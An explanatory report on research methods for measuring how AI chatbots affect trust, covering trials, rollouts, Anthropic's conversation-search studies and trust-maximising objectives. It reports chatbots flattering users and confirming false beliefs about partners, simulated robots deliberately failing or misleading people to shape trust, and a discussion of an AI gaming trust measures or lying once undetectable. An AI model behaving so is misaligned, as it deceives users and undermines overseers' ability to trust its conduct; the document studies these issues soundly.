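If distrustful people are more likely to use a chatbot, there could be a large gap in trust between users and non-users even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, half of whom trust others, and 20% of the trusting half and 40% of the distrustful half take up a chatbot. Of the 300 users, 100 (33%) trust others, compared with 400 (57%) of the 700 non-users. A survey would show a gap of 24 percentage points, although nobody's trust has changed.

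The study is weak evidence that this happens. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas used a statistical model to predict who would choose the chatbot in three situations where it was popular. The model scored between 0.54 and 0.63 on a standard measure of how well it separated those who chose the chatbot from those who didn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers also raise the opposite possibility, that people who let machines make judgements for them gradually lose trust in one another.

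Researchers can get some idea of the order of events by surveying the same people repeatedly. Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Those who felt less connected to others later used social chatbots more. More chatbot use also predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but not on a broader measure of connection. So causation may run both ways, or something else, such as a divorce, may cause both. Long studies also lose participants. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), only 439 of 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI answered a second survey about a year later, and those who stayed may differ from those who left.

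### Assigning people to use a chatbot

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who uses the system. With enough participants, the groups should then be similar in every other way, including how much they trusted people beforehand. The conclusions researchers can draw depend on what they compare.

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics, which made nine groups. Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. But every group used a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out other causes of these changes, such as holidays or the season.

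The version Fang and colleagues released in March 2025 reported that voice users ended up less lonely than text users who had spent the same time with the chatbot. But people with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and people with text averaged 4.4, so a text user who spent as long as a typical user of the engaging voice was unusually keen. Adjusting for time therefore compares different kinds of people and undoes some of the benefit of randomising. The revised version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

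Heavier users were lonelier in both versions. But participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk to chatbots for longer, so this result has the same weakness as a survey. The study measured trust only in the chatbot, and only at the end.

A French trial compared people who were asked to use a chatbot with people who were not. The plan, set out in advance in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), was for half the participants to have at least one conversation a day about personal matters with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. Fréget and colleagues found that the conversations increased loneliness and depressed mood, lowered life satisfaction, and led people to eat more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, an article for Fortune, reports that the trial had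 12,365 participants and that those in the chatbot group also spent less time with friends and family.

This is strong evidence about the effect of instructing people to hold such conversations, but the instruction had participants both talk to a machine and think about their feelings every day for a month. A third group that kept a diary could have separated the two effects. The trial also provides little evidence about people who mostly use chatbots for work.

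### Asking people to stop

Most people who might join a trial today already use AI, so some researchers ask them to stop using it temporarily. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks. Half had to avoid AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI web addresses and checked for new messages in each person's ChatGPT account, including messages sent from a phone.

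Those who stopped for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the others and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have put to a chatbot. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the trial.

The result applies to people who would give up AI for $40 a week. It also combines the effects of losing the chatbot and suddenly changing routine, and two weeks without AI can't show what life would be like for someone who had never used it. Dropout may also have distorted the result. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, perhaps because the first group stood to earn an $80 bonus and the second less than $6. If less lonely people were more likely to drop out of the one-day group, those who remained would be lonelier on average than the original group.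 Zhao and colleagues adjusted for dropout as well as they could and got similar estimates.

Neither of these trials reports a result for trust in other people. Trust in strangers could easily change in a different way from time spent with friends. The French plan lists loneliness, mood, meals, meetings and satisfaction with friends, but no question about trust. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) includes trust in the chatbot as an outcome, but not trust in other people. Dvorak and colleagues measured trust towards a person in games where ChatGPT sometimes decided for the other player, but they did not measure whether that trust changed over weeks of using AI. Among the long trials of 2026, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge is still the best source on social trust, but it tested social media feeds rather than chatbots.

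### A newspaper's quiz about AI images

The best field experiment on AI and institutional trust took place at the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a large German newspaper. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when readers learn how hard it is to recognise AI-made images. In February and March 2025, 17,199 people, nearly all of them subscribers, took one of two picture quizzes. In one, participants had to identify the AI-made image in each of three pairs, and they got 28% of the answers right. In the other, they had to identify where photographs had been taken, and they got 88% right.

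People who took the AI quiz became about 0.3 standard deviations more concerned about misinformation. They also trusted every news source in the survey less, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung itself. The average fall in trust was 0.1 standard deviations according to the 2025 paper, but 0.05 according to slides that Campante and colleagues presented in July 2026.

Yet their daily visits to the newspaper's website rose by about 2.5% over the next three days, compared with those of people who took the other quiz. Five months later, they were about a third less likely to have cancelled their subscriptions.

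Campante and colleagues explain this by comparing the newspaper with its competitors. Suppose a reader thinks a newspaper is right 90% of the time and social media posts are right 60% of the time. After the quiz, the reader lowers these estimates to 85% and 40%. The reader trusts the newspaper less, but its advantage has grown from 30 points to 45, so the reader has more reason to pay for it. The survey answers loosely fit this explanation. On a scale with a maximum of 3, trust in the newspaper fell by 0.02 from about 2.9, while trust in X fell by 0.03 from about 0.25.

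The quiz may also have worked as an advertisement, by presenting the newspaper as a guide to spotting fakes. Either way, the result gives reason for caution about Kuipers's chain from trust to cooperation, because people may depend more on the source they distrust least when every source becomes less reliable. Researchers needed both the survey, which showed the fall in trust, and the subscription records, which showed that cancellations had not risen as the survey alone would suggest.

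The experiment changed what readers knew about AI images, so it can't show how much the images themselves have damaged trust. The effect on trust may also be temporary. A survey of a different sample in February 2026 found no measurable effect on trust or on concern about misinformation.

### Holdout groups

The difference in cancellations was unclear after two months and clear only after three. A company that tests a new feature for two weeks would miss an effect like this. To catch slow changes, it can keep a randomly chosen "holdout group", perhaps 1% of users, on the old version for a year or more. OpenAI's test before its April 2025 update suggested that users liked the new version, but a holdout group could show whether they still liked it a year later and whether they trusted their friends any less.

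Holdout groups have their own problems. After a year, the two groups will differ by dozens of updates, so the company may learn that trust has changed without learning which update changed it. Members of the holdout group may get the missing feature from a competitor. The problem that matters most for trust is that they also live among people who have the new version.

### When the harm reaches non-users

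Suppose half the adults in a town use a chatbot that tells them they are always in the right. The users apologise less, so both users and non-users find their neighbours less reliable. Without the chatbot, 50% of residents would have said that most people can be trusted. The chatbot lowers this share by 4 percentage points among users and 3 among non-users.

| Group | Share who trust most people |
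|---|---|
| Users in the town | 46% |
| Non-users in the town | 47% |
| People in similar towns without the chatbot | 50% |

A trial that randomly assigned residents of this town to use the chatbot or not would find an effect of 1 point. This correctly measures how much difference using the chatbot makes when half the town already uses it. But average trust in the town has fallen by 3.5 points, which only the comparison with towns without the chatbot shows. An ordinary trial measures the difference between users and non-users, so it understates a system's harm more when the system does more harm to non-users.

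Researchers can measure both effects by randomising in two stages, first choosing which towns get the chatbot and then who gets it within those towns. Comparing non-users in the chosen towns with people in the other towns gives the spillover, here 3 points. If the researchers also vary the share of users, from a tenth of residents in some towns to most of them in others, they can see whether the damage grows steadily or speeds up once the chatbot is common. Kuipers's argument is about widespread use, so this would test it more directly than any trial so far.

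Towns unaffected by chatbots are hard to find, because people anywhere can open a popular one on their phones and many of their friends live elsewhere. Researchers could instead give free chatbot subscriptions to everyone in randomly chosen towns, schools or workplaces. This would show the effect of additional use, but not how much trust had changed since chatbots first appeared.

### How many people a trial needs

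Effects on trust are probably small, and small effects need large trials. Suppose 35% of one group and 37% of another would say that most people can be trusted. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

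where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and 7.85 comes from the 80% and 5% requirements. With 0.35 and 0.37, this gives about 9,040, and a common correction for approximations in the formula raises it to about 9,100. To detect a difference of 1 point, the trial would need about four times as many.

By the same formula, the abstention trial by Zhao and colleagues, which ended with about 250 people in each group, could reliably have detected only a change of about 12 points or more in the answers to such a question. The French trial could have detected a change of 2 or 3 points if it had asked about trust.

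Asking everyone the same question before the trial helps a little. Carlin and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.44 between people's earlier and later answers. At that correlation, accounting for the earlier answers removes about a fifth of the variation, so the trial needs about a fifth fewer people.

When people ignore their instructions, the measured effect gets smaller. If a chatbot changes trust by 2 points among those who use it, but only half of the people told to use it do so, the difference between the groups shrinks to 1 point. Researchers can't just drop those who disobeyed, because those people may have been more or less trusting than the others from the start.

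Randomising whole communities is more expensive still. Neighbours tend to give similar answers, so surveying a second person in the same town adds less information than surveying someone in a new one. An intra-community correlation of 0.02 means that differences between communities account for 2% of the variation in answers. For communities of m people, the required number rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × 0.02

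With 100 people per community, the factor is 2.98, so each group needs about 27,100 people in 271 communities. Surveying more people in each community is a poor substitute for adding communities. With 1,000 people per community, the factor is almost 21, so each group would still need 191 communities and about 191,000 people.

### Launches, bans and outages

A company that launches a chatbot in one region after another unintentionally carries out part of such an experiment, because the regions still waiting can serve as a comparison. This works best when the company picks the order at random. More often it starts where it expects the most customers or the fewest legal problems, and trust may already have been changing differently there. Once every region has the chatbot, there is no comparison left, so the design can't measure effects that take longer to appear than the whole rollout takes.

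Slow effects can also mislead analysts who compare the wrong regions. Suppose trust falls by 1 point a year wherever the chatbot is available, and the chatbot reaches the north in 2027 and the south in 2028. In the first year after the southern launch, trust falls by 1 point in both regions, so an analyst who uses the north as the comparison will find no effect. The right comparison is a region that doesn't have the chatbot yet.

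Bans allow a similar calculation, known as difference-in-differences. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023 after an order from the country's data protection authority. In an invented example, the share of Italians who trust most people rises from 43% to 45% during the ban, while in Spain, which had no ban, it rises from 40% to 41%. Subtracting Spain's 1-point rise from Italy's 2-point rise gives an estimated effect of the ban of 1 point. Permanent differences between the countries cancel out, and so does anything that affected both equally.

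The estimate is right only if Italian trust would have risen by the same amount as Spanish trust without the ban. Analysts can check whether the two moved together in earlier years, but not what would have happened that April without the ban. A political scandal in Italy that month would distort the comparison, and surveying more Italians would not fix this because only one country had a ban. The ban itself could also affect trust, for example by making people suspicious of AI or grateful to the regulator. Some people would also keep using the chatbot through software that hides their location.

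Four weeks is probably too short for social trust to recover, even if the chatbot had damaged it. In the experiment on X's ranked feed, people who switched the ranking off did not return to their earlier political views. If trust does not change during a ban, that is therefore only weak evidence that the system did no harm. Outages usually last only hours, so they are even less useful for studying trust. But they can show whether people who lose their chatbot turn to colleagues instead, if someone was already recording whom they ask.

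### What companies know and what researchers can get

All these designs depend on knowing who used which version of a system, and when. Companies hold those records, along with the conversations, the results of internal tests and the membership of any holdout groups. Researchers outside the companies have to get data in other ways. Zhao and colleagues relied on a browser extension, and only 326 of the 442 people in their follow-up survey shared their ChatGPT usage records. Fréget and colleagues did not see any conversations and relied on participants to count the days on which they had one. Fang and colleagues had co-authors at OpenAI. Campante and colleagues had a co-author at the newspaper, but could still link quiz answers to reading habits for only about 6,000 people.

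Working with a company gives researchers better data, but the company can decide which questions they ask. It may also change its product during the study, as Meta did with its emergency measures around the 2020 US election.

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to some of this information. This route covers online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator for data that these companies do not publish. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data safe. If the regulator approves the application, the company must provide the data, though it can ask for changes to the request to protect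 trade secrets or the security of its service. The rules list the results of tests on new features as an example of data researchers may request, so the results of a completed holdout experiment could qualify.

The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which under the Act include harm to civic discourse, elections, public health and fundamental rights. The Act does not list social trust, so an applicant would have to show how a loss of trust contributes to one of these risks. A chatbot that operates as a separate service falls under these rules only if the Commission designates it.

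The Act gives researchers access to data but no power to make a company run an experiment. Researchers studying spillovers would still have to survey non-users, because a company has few records of people who have never used its product and little commercial reason to ask them whether they trust their neighbours.

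## Detecting effects nobody predicted

Even a well-designed trial measures only the outcomes its designers chose. If the conversations with AI tools in the French trial had made people warier of strangers, the results would not have shown it. To catch such effects, researchers have to search widely without knowing what they are looking for, which also turns up effects that aren't real.

In a 1936 paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the sociologist Robert Merton listed five reasons why actions have unforeseen results. People may lack knowledge, or make an error, such as assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so much that they ignore the others, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Their values may require an action regardless of its consequences. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour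 it describes. Merton thought Marx's prediction that workers would grow poorer had helped them to organise, which slowed the trend.

More research helps with the first two causes but not much with the third. The third, a focus on immediate results, is built into the bookshop software, which counts only this month's income. Merton also pointed out that unforeseen results need not be bad. For example, the German newspaper's quiz about AI images lowered trust in the paper but reduced cancellations.

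Similarly, Kuipers's *Trust and Cooperation* calls a factor missing from a model an "unknown unknown" if its absence is unsuspected. Whether a factor qualifies can depend on who is using the model. A designer may leave out trust deliberately, but a shop manager who buys the software may never learn of the omission. Kuipers worries most about models that are usually right, because people come to rely on them before an unusual case arises.

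### Asking about many outcomes

The simplest way to widen a trial is to measure more outcomes. Researchers might compare chatbot users with non-users on forty outcomes, from trust in neighbours to unpaid bills. This can reveal a change that nobody expected, but only in an outcome the researchers chose to measure.

Testing 40 outcomes also produces false alarms. If the chatbot has no effect and the researchers test each outcome at the 5% level, they will get an average of 2 significant results by chance (40 × 0.05). If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

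One solution is to divide the 5% by the number of tests and accept only results with a p-value below 0.00125. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the chatbot had no effect.) The stricter threshold keeps the chance of one or more false alarms to 5% or less, but makes real effects harder to find. By the formula in the previous section, detecting a rise from 35% to 37% would take about 19,100 people in each group instead of 9,040.

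*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed a less strict standard, which limits the expected proportion of false findings among those the researchers accept. The researchers rank the p-values from smallest to largest and compare each with its rank multiplied by 0.05/40. They find the largest p-value that is within its threshold, then accept that result and every result with a smaller p-value. In this invented example, the other 33 outcomes have p-values above 0.05.

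| Rank | Outcome | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trust in online sellers | 0.0004 | 0.00125 |
| 2 | Time with friends | 0.0011 | 0.00250 |
| 3 | Lending things to neighbours | 0.0030 | 0.00375 |
| 4 | Trust in news media | 0.0048 | 0.00500 |
| 5 | Hours of sleep | 0.0210 | 0.00625 |
| 6 | Trust in doctors | 0.0340 | 0.00750 |
| 7 | Volunteering | 0.0460 | 0.00875 |

Without any correction, the researchers would report all seven results. The strict rule keeps two and the method of Benjamini and Hochberg keeps four.

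Researchers can also check unexpected findings by splitting the sample. They search one part freely, write down what they find, and test only those findings on the untouched part. A false alarm from the first part has only a 5% chance of passing a second test at the 5% level. But each part is smaller than the full sample, so the search may miss a modest effect.

*Split-Sample Strategies for Avoiding False Discoveries* (Anderson and Magruder, 2017) recommends that, when some hypotheses matter more than others, researchers commit to the most important ones in advance and use the split sample to look for the rest. Researchers studying trust could specify the question about "most people" before the trial and still search the other 39 outcomes.

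### Interviews and complaints

Open-ended interviews can uncover outcomes that belong on the list. In the trial where people gave up AI for two weeks, for example, some said they had turned to friends or colleagues instead. A researcher who spends time in a workplace might notice the same thing without anyone mentioning it.

A few dozen interviews will probably pick up common experiences. If 5% of people have had a particular experience, there is a 79% chance that at least one of 30 randomly chosen interviewees has had it. If only 1% have, the chance is 26%. Interviews can't measure very precisely how common an experience is, and people may blame a chatbot for a change that had another cause.

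Complaints cover far more people. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model selected 575,000 that described harm from AI or worries about it, and sorted them into 12 categories and 47 narrower types. It built these categories from the posts rather than from an expert list.

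The researchers then compared their categories with 24 risks from a list compiled by experts. The categories fully covered 13 of the risks, partly covered eight and missed three, including the concentration of power. The researchers also found harms that the expert list lacked, such as grief when a company withdraws or changes an AI companion.

None of the 47 types is a loss of trust in other people. Such a loss could still be happening, because people complain only about things they have noticed and can connect to AI. Someone whose neighbour has become less helpful is unlikely to suspect that the neighbour's use of a chatbot is the cause. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and more highly educated than the general population. In a check of 100 posts, about three in ten of those the model had selected did not describe an AI harm.

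Incident databases have a similar weakness. They help investigators find cases, but they can't show how often incidents happen, because nobody knows how many go unreported. Rowe and colleagues put the OECD's collection, which is drawn from news reports, at more than 17,000 incidents, and the volunteer-supported AI Incident Database at more than 1,600 reports. A rise in recorded incidents may only mean that journalists have become more interested.

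### Searching conversations without reading them

AI companies hold records of what people say to their systems. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to search these records for uses and risks the company had not anticipated. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. The tool groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. For general research, the tool discards groups that come from too few accounts, and analysts see only the descriptions and totals.

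In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, the tool reproduced the known mix of subjects with 94% accuracy. It can also find patterns that aren't visible in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request looked harmless, but Anthropic investigated and found a coordinated spam operation.

The tool is poor at finding rare events, and it has no data on what people do after they close the chat. Mistakes are also hard to spot. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups use the tool, since renamed Anthropic Insights, on about 250,000 conversations each (Anthropic, 2026). The groups wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation and first tested them on public chats, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Anthropic's data, and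 nobody could read those conversations to find out why.

Researchers can avoid depending on a company for data by paying users for their chat histories. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) did this with ChatGPT and Gemini conversations, and could check its classifications against the original text. But people who agree to sell their conversations may differ from those who don't, especially if people with embarrassing conversations are less willing to sell them.

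### What 1.5 million conversations showed

*Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) is the largest study of this kind that bears on trust. It used Anthropic's tool to search 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025, for situational disempowerment. The paper defines this as the extent to which a person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions conflict with those values.

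A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model removed conversations where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Potential for | What happens in the conversation | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
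|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms doubtful or false ideas | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user lets Claude decide what is right | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over personal decisions or messages | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but at this rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severely distorted beliefs. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software.

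Much of what the researchers found concerns trust between people, which they did not set out to study. When Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, the most common subject was what another person thought or felt. In some groups of conversations, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side. In others, it confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or colleagues were conspiring against them. A questionnaire about loneliness would not have detected this. But the search was only partly open-ended, because the researchers chose the three kinds of distortion before they looked for patterns within them.

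They also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had taken actions that seemed to conflict with their values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote and regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues regard these rates as lower limits, since most people who regret a message have no reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

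In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, or its users, or the kinds of conversation that people chose to rate. Conversations with this potential got more thumbs-up than average. Ratings fell below average when users had acted against their values, but stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs. As in the experiments on flattery, people don't mark down an answer that has misled them if they still believe it.

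The rates are less certain than they look. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreement. Small errors also matter more when events are rare. In a million conversations, the model would label about 760 as having severe potential for distorted beliefs. If it wrongly gave that label to only one in 5,000 harmless conversations, about 200 of the 760 would be mistakes.

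The biggest gap is that the partner or colleague never appears. Nobody knows whether the "toxic" partner was abusive, in which case losing trust in them was sensible. Nobody knows either whether the user would have reached the same view without Claude. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a 2026 paper on detecting psychological risks in chats, warns that such detections "are not evidence of harm to any individual user". Anthropic has acknowledged that it could not see Claude's effects outside the chat. In April 2026 it launched a survey of users about changes in their work, but this still leaves out people who don't use Claude.

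### Releasing a system in stages

A company can limit the damage from surprises by giving a system to 1% of its users, then 10%, then everyone, and looking for problems at each stage. A small stage can miss rare harms. If a system seriously harms one user in 10,000, a stage with 5,000 users has a 39% chance of including at least one such person. A stage with 100,000 would include about ten.

Monitoring also has to cover more than user approval, as OpenAI learned from the GPT-4o update. Anthropic took a more open-ended approach in October 2024, when it released a model that could operate a computer. According to Tamkin and colleagues, the company knew it could not foresee every risk, so it searched a large sample of the resulting conversations for unexpected uses and adjusted its safeguards.

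Early stages of a rollout are worst at revealing harm to non-users. When 1% of a town uses a chatbot, most residents seldom deal with anyone it has influenced. An effect that depends on widespread use may appear only in the last stage, when withdrawing the system is hardest. The company would need to pause between later stages long enough to survey non-users as well as users, and to keep a holdout group after the final stage.

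### Simulated societies

Researchers can simulate widespread use of an AI system before it happens. They write rules for how simulated people behave, let them interact, and observe the results. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) uses simulation to study when public trust in government AI recovers from a controversy.

In their model, each person's trust depends on the trust of those around them, their own initial trust and how much controversy they perceive. Controversy depends on past controversy and on trust. The two most important parameters are β, which represents how strongly one controversy leads to more, and γ, which represents how slowly people forget. With the values the researchers chose for everything else, a disturbance dies away if β + γ is below about 1 and grows if it is above.

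For example, if β is 0.4 and γ is 0.5, about nine tenths of a disturbance remains after each step, and about half after seven steps. If β rises to 0.55, the disturbance grows by about 5% per step. Whether a disturbance fades or grows doesn't depend on the initial level of trust, so a widely trusted system can be less stable than a distrusted one. This hypothesis is useful because a government that watched only the level of trust would miss the danger.

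The simulations had five or ten people and used numbers that the researchers did not estimate from data, so they are not evidence about any real government. The researchers also assumed that higher trust makes controversies more intense, because people pay more attention when something they trusted fails. One could just as reasonably assume that distrustful people find more to complain about.

That choice can reverse the result. Suppose everyone gives the trust of those around them a weight of 0.9, β + γ is 0.9, and each unit of controversy lowers trust by 0.05. If each unit of trust adds 0.4 to later controversy, disturbances shrink by about 9% per step. If it subtracts 0.4 instead, they grow by about 4% per step, because a loss of trust raises controversy, which lowers trust further. Anyone using the model to predict a collapse of trust would first need to find out which assumption is closer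 to the truth.

### A monitoring plan for software that negotiates rents

Suppose a company wants to sell landlords an AI system that negotiates rents with tenants by text message. The system's objective is to maximise the total rent collected over the next year. The company expects rents to rise and some tenants to move out. It doesn't expect tenants to stop reporting leaks, but they might if they learn that the system treats a repair request as a sign that they plan to stay and will accept a higher rent.

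The company could choose 60 similar towns and randomly pick 30 to get the system first. In those towns, it would offer the system to a random half of the landlords who want it. Independent researchers would start collecting the following information six months before launch and continue for at least two years.

| Group | Records | Survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| Landlords offered the system | Rents, empty flats, repair costs | Trust in tenants, how often they check references |
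| Their tenants | Repair requests, late payments, disputes, moves | Trust in their landlord, what they avoid telling the landlord |
| Other landlords and tenants in the same towns | The same records | Trust in landlords or tenants in general, and in most people |
| Landlords and tenants in the 30 waiting towns | The same records | All of the above |

Before launch, the researchers would name three main outcomes: tenants' trust in their own landlord, other tenants' trust in landlords in general, and how often tenants get independent advice before signing a lease. The last would show whether tenants had started to take more precautions. The researchers would treat all other outcomes as exploratory.

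The researchers would also interview 60 people before launch, then again three months and a year after it. At least 20 of them would not deal with the system. Anyone, including neighbours, could submit a complaint. The company would keep every message the system sent, and a language model would group the messages to look for tactics such as inventing a rival tenant, much as the vending-machine agents invented rival offers. With tenants' permission, researchers would read a random sample of messages to check the groups.

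To reduce the risk of false positives, the researchers would search the exploratory outcomes in half of the towns, with equal numbers from the launch and waiting groups. If, for example, repair requests there fell from 50 to 40 a month per 1,000 flats where landlords use the system, and the result remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, the researchers would write down that finding and then test it in the other 30 towns. With so few towns, they could confirm only fairly large effects.

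A confirmed fall in reported leaks could still be good news if landlords were using the extra rent to maintain their buildings. To find out, inspectors would visit randomly chosen flats in both groups of towns. If they found as many leaks in the towns where tenants reported fewer as in the other towns, tenants would be hiding leaks, and the interviews might explain why.

The plan also needs someone outside the company with the power to stop the rollout, and a rule for when to stop it, such as when repair requests are confirmed to have fallen but leaks have not. Complaints about Robodebt reached the newspapers almost three years before the department stopped raising debts that way.

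## When measured trust becomes the objective

If leaving trust out of an objective causes harm, rewarding the agent for raising measured trust may not fix it. Suppose the bookseller surveys customers every month and tells the software to maximise their average trust in the shop. If the software stopped selling customers' records, the average would not move, because customers don't know about the sales. A birthday message and a banner about privacy might raise it by half a point, so the software would use both and keep selling the records.

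Kuipers's trustworthiness term rewards an agent for its own conduct, whereas a survey score rewards it for what people believe about that conduct. Goodhart's law therefore applies to the survey score, and Cheng and colleagues have already shown that flattery can raise users' trust.

Maximising trust can also make an agent worse at its job. Chen et al. (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, simulated a robot that clears bottles, a can and a glass from a table while a person watches and can step in. The robot fails with the glass nine times in ten. A robot that maximised trust went for the glass first, when people trusted it least and were most likely to step in. Over 10,000 runs, it averaged −1.65, compared with −1.36 for one that maximised the team's performance. The performance-maximising robot sometimes failed with the bottles on purpose, so that an overconfident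 person would take over the glass. That is deceptive too, but the robot had no way to tell the person that it was bad with glasses.

A small reward for gaining trust may still be useful alongside another goal. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a robot that scouts buildings and advises a person whether to wear protective gear. In the simulation, people who distrust the robot tend to do the opposite of what it recommends. A robot rewarded only for the mission deliberately gave these people bad advice. Adding a reward for gaining trust, which shrank as the mission went on, corrected this with little loss of performance. The study had no human participants, and the result depends on its assumption about how distrustful people respond to advice.

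### An AI system that maximises trust

Two participants in an AI safety research programme posted a bolder proposal online for discussion. They asked what would happen if a very capable AI system's only goal were to maximise the total trust adults place in it over time.

They argue that trust takes a long time to build but can be lost quickly. People often lie to gain trust because they need it only briefly, as a swindler needs it only until the money arrives. A system that pursued trust for its own sake would need it indefinitely, and every lie would carry a lasting risk of discovery, so honesty might be the better strategy. The system might even try to reduce conflict and disinformation, because people who are less afraid of one another trust more easily.

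Whether honesty earns more trust in the long run depends on how likely lies are to be discovered and how much future years count. In a hypothetical example, an honest system holds trust at 60 points out of 100 every year, while a dishonest one holds it at 90 until people discover its lies and at zero from then on. If each year counts for 5% less than the one before, honesty is worth 1,200 points in total. Dishonesty is worth about 620 if the chance of discovery is 10% a year, but about 1,510 if it is 1%. The two strategies are equal at about 2.6%. If each year counts for only 1% less, the break-even chance falls to about 0.5%. Giving the future more weight therefore favours honesty, but a system that hides its lies well enough will still do better by lying.

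Commenters made this objection more general, arguing that any measure of trust, such as a survey, can be gamed, and that a system would switch to deception once it was confident of getting away with it. A co-author of the proposal replied that this is true of every objective, but that trust has an advantage over other objectives because gaming the measure would undermine justified, long-term trust. He conceded that the proposal left out the hard part, which is defining trust in a way that excludes fakes.

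The reply assumes, without showing, that the score can distinguish justified from unjustified trust. Gaming a survey undermines justified trust, but the system loses points only if the score can make that distinction. Someone would have to measure whether the system deserved the trust, and could then reward it for that directly. The assumption that discovery destroys trust is also doubtful. One commenter pointed out that people often stay loyal to leaders they know to be liars. The authors did not claim that their system would be safe. They noted that a system that cared mostly about the far future might imprison everybody now to prevent wars, and expect later generations to be grateful.

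### Trust in the right places

The philosopher Onora O'Neill rejects the goal of increasing trust. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she argues that trust benefits the people who give it only when the recipient deserves it, though misplaced trust is valuable to anyone "in the business of duping others". Investors who trusted Bernard Madoff lost their savings, and parents who distrusted the measles vaccine put their children at risk.

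Opinion polls can't separate these cases. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of people said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists, but neither figure shows which doctors or journalists are honest. O'Neill adds that untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness to succeed. Trustworthiness is therefore much harder to measure than trust, even though it is what people need to know about.

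Researchers can partly measure whether people's trust in an AI system's advice is well placed by recording how often they follow it when it is right and when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. Someone who accepts all the advice of a system that is right 90% of the time will usually do well, but isn't distinguishing good advice from bad.

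Jones, Wong and colleagues, in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI adviser that had either always been right or always been wrong. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), gave people a chatbot that was right on some problems and wrong on others, and counted how often those who consulted it used its answer.

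| Experiment | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, participants learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% | +46 |
| Jones and colleagues, participants did not learn them | 38% | 48% | −10 |
| Shaw and Nave, first study | 92.7% | 79.8% | +12.9 |

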